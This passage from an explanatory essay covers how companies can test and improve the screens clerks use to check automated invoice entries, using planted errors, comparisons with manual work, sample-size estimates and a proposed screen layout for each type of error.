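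Overseers also need to feel free to reject work. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system was right. An interface can make rejection easier by offering "can't tell" as a third choice, but overseers won't use it if their managers treat that answer as a failure.

### Testing a screen with planted errors

To find out whether a screen works, a company has to know which results are wrong before clerks check them. The simplest way is to plant errors. Two people check a set of old entries and agree on the right answers. Somebody then changes some of the entries, using the kinds of error the software makes, and clerks check the set with either the old screen or a new one.

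*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where researchers discussed how to measure oversight. One group suggested measuring how well people detect errors, how long they take to resolve them, how much mental effort they need, and how well the AI system performs with and without oversight. These measures are sensible, though the report doesn't set a minimum standard for them. Another group noted that deciding how much oversight is "sufficient" requires a value judgement.

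The comparison should also include people who do the whole job by hand. These invented results show why:

| Method | Wrong entries left out of 200 | Good entries rejected | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software without checking | 10 | 0 | None |
| Software and the old screen | 5 | 2 | 6.7 hours |
| Software and the new screen | 3 | 3 | 5 hours |
| Clerk entering everything by hand | 4 | Not applicable | 10 hours |

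A company that compared only the two screens would learn that the new one is faster and catches more errors. The last row shows that the old screen left more errors than working by hand, so the company had been giving up some accuracy for speed, perhaps without realising it.

The test should also record how confident people are about each decision. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, using the new interface made people more confident in their decisions when they missed errors. An average over all decisions could hide this, because people may be more confident about everything.

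In the table, clerks catch 50% of errors with the old screen and 70% with the new one. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference of that size, the company's test would need about 93 planted errors for each screen. The earlier studies of web agents had only 24 or 28 wrong answers for each interface, so they could easily have missed an improvement this large.

Planting many errors in a small test set saves time, but it makes people look better at checking than they are. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people searching pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If 5% of the software's entries are normally wrong, about 5% should be wrong in the test. Testing each screen then requires about 1,860 entries, which is a lot of work for one clerk but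 manageable for a large office.

Airports plant errors during ordinary work, using a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds an artificial image of a threat, such as a gun or a bomb, to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get a message when they detect the threat, or when they miss it by not responding in time. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends using a large, realistic collection of threats and combining results over a long period, because a few images provide little information about one person's performance. Some items are much harder to recognise than others, depending on the angle and on what else is in the bag.

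A company could plant errors in its ledger too, as long as the software removes them before any money leaves the bank. Planted errors may improve checking as well as measure it, since students who saw the life-support aid fail early were much less likely to follow its later mistake. But they cover only the kinds of mistake somebody thought of, so a clerk who catches wrong amounts may still miss a new kind of fraud.

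### A better screen for invoices

The clerk's old screen showed each ledger entry next to an image of its invoice. A better one would have something for each type of error:

| Type of error | What the screen shows | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | The entry next to the original image of the whole box with the subtotal, tax and total | Compares the entry with the total, and checks any assumption about currency |
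| Wrong supplier | The name, tax number and bank account on the invoice, next to those in the supplier record | Looks for differences, and phones the supplier on a known number if the bank account has changed |
| Wrong account code | The description of the purchase and the rule the software applied | Decides whether the rule fits; for 30 random entries, chooses a code before seeing the software's |
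| Duplicate | Other entries from that supplier in the past year with the same invoice number or amount | Decides whether the company owes the money twice |
| Unreadable scan | "Not read", with no guess at the amount | Asks for a new copy |
| Goods that never arrived | The delivery record, or "no delivery record found" | Asks the person who placed the order |
| Missing invoice | A separate page listing mailroom numbers that have no entry | Finds the invoice and has it entered |

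The page for missing invoices takes little time to check because a computer can compare the mailroom's numbers with the ledger's and show only the gaps. The software should display possible duplicates only when it finds some, so most entries would need no extra reading.

Each entry would have buttons for "approve", "correct" and "can't tell". If the clerk corrects something that may affect other invoices, the software would list those invoices before making any change. For large payments, the "approve" button could appear next to the amount and bank account, so that the clerk sees both when confirming.

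Suppose the clerk needs 25 seconds to check the amount and supplier on each entry, 15 seconds for each code the software has already shown, and a minute for each of the 30 other codes. With another 20 minutes for duplicates, missing invoices and other exceptions, the batch takes about three hours instead of almost seven. These times are guesses, and the company would have to test the screen with planted errors to find out whether the clerk catches more mistakes or only finishes sooner.

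The clerk still needs a record from outside the company to find an invoice that never reached the mailroom. Many suppliers will send a statement of unpaid invoices on request, so the clerk could ask the largest suppliers for one every few months and check that each listed invoice is in the ledger.
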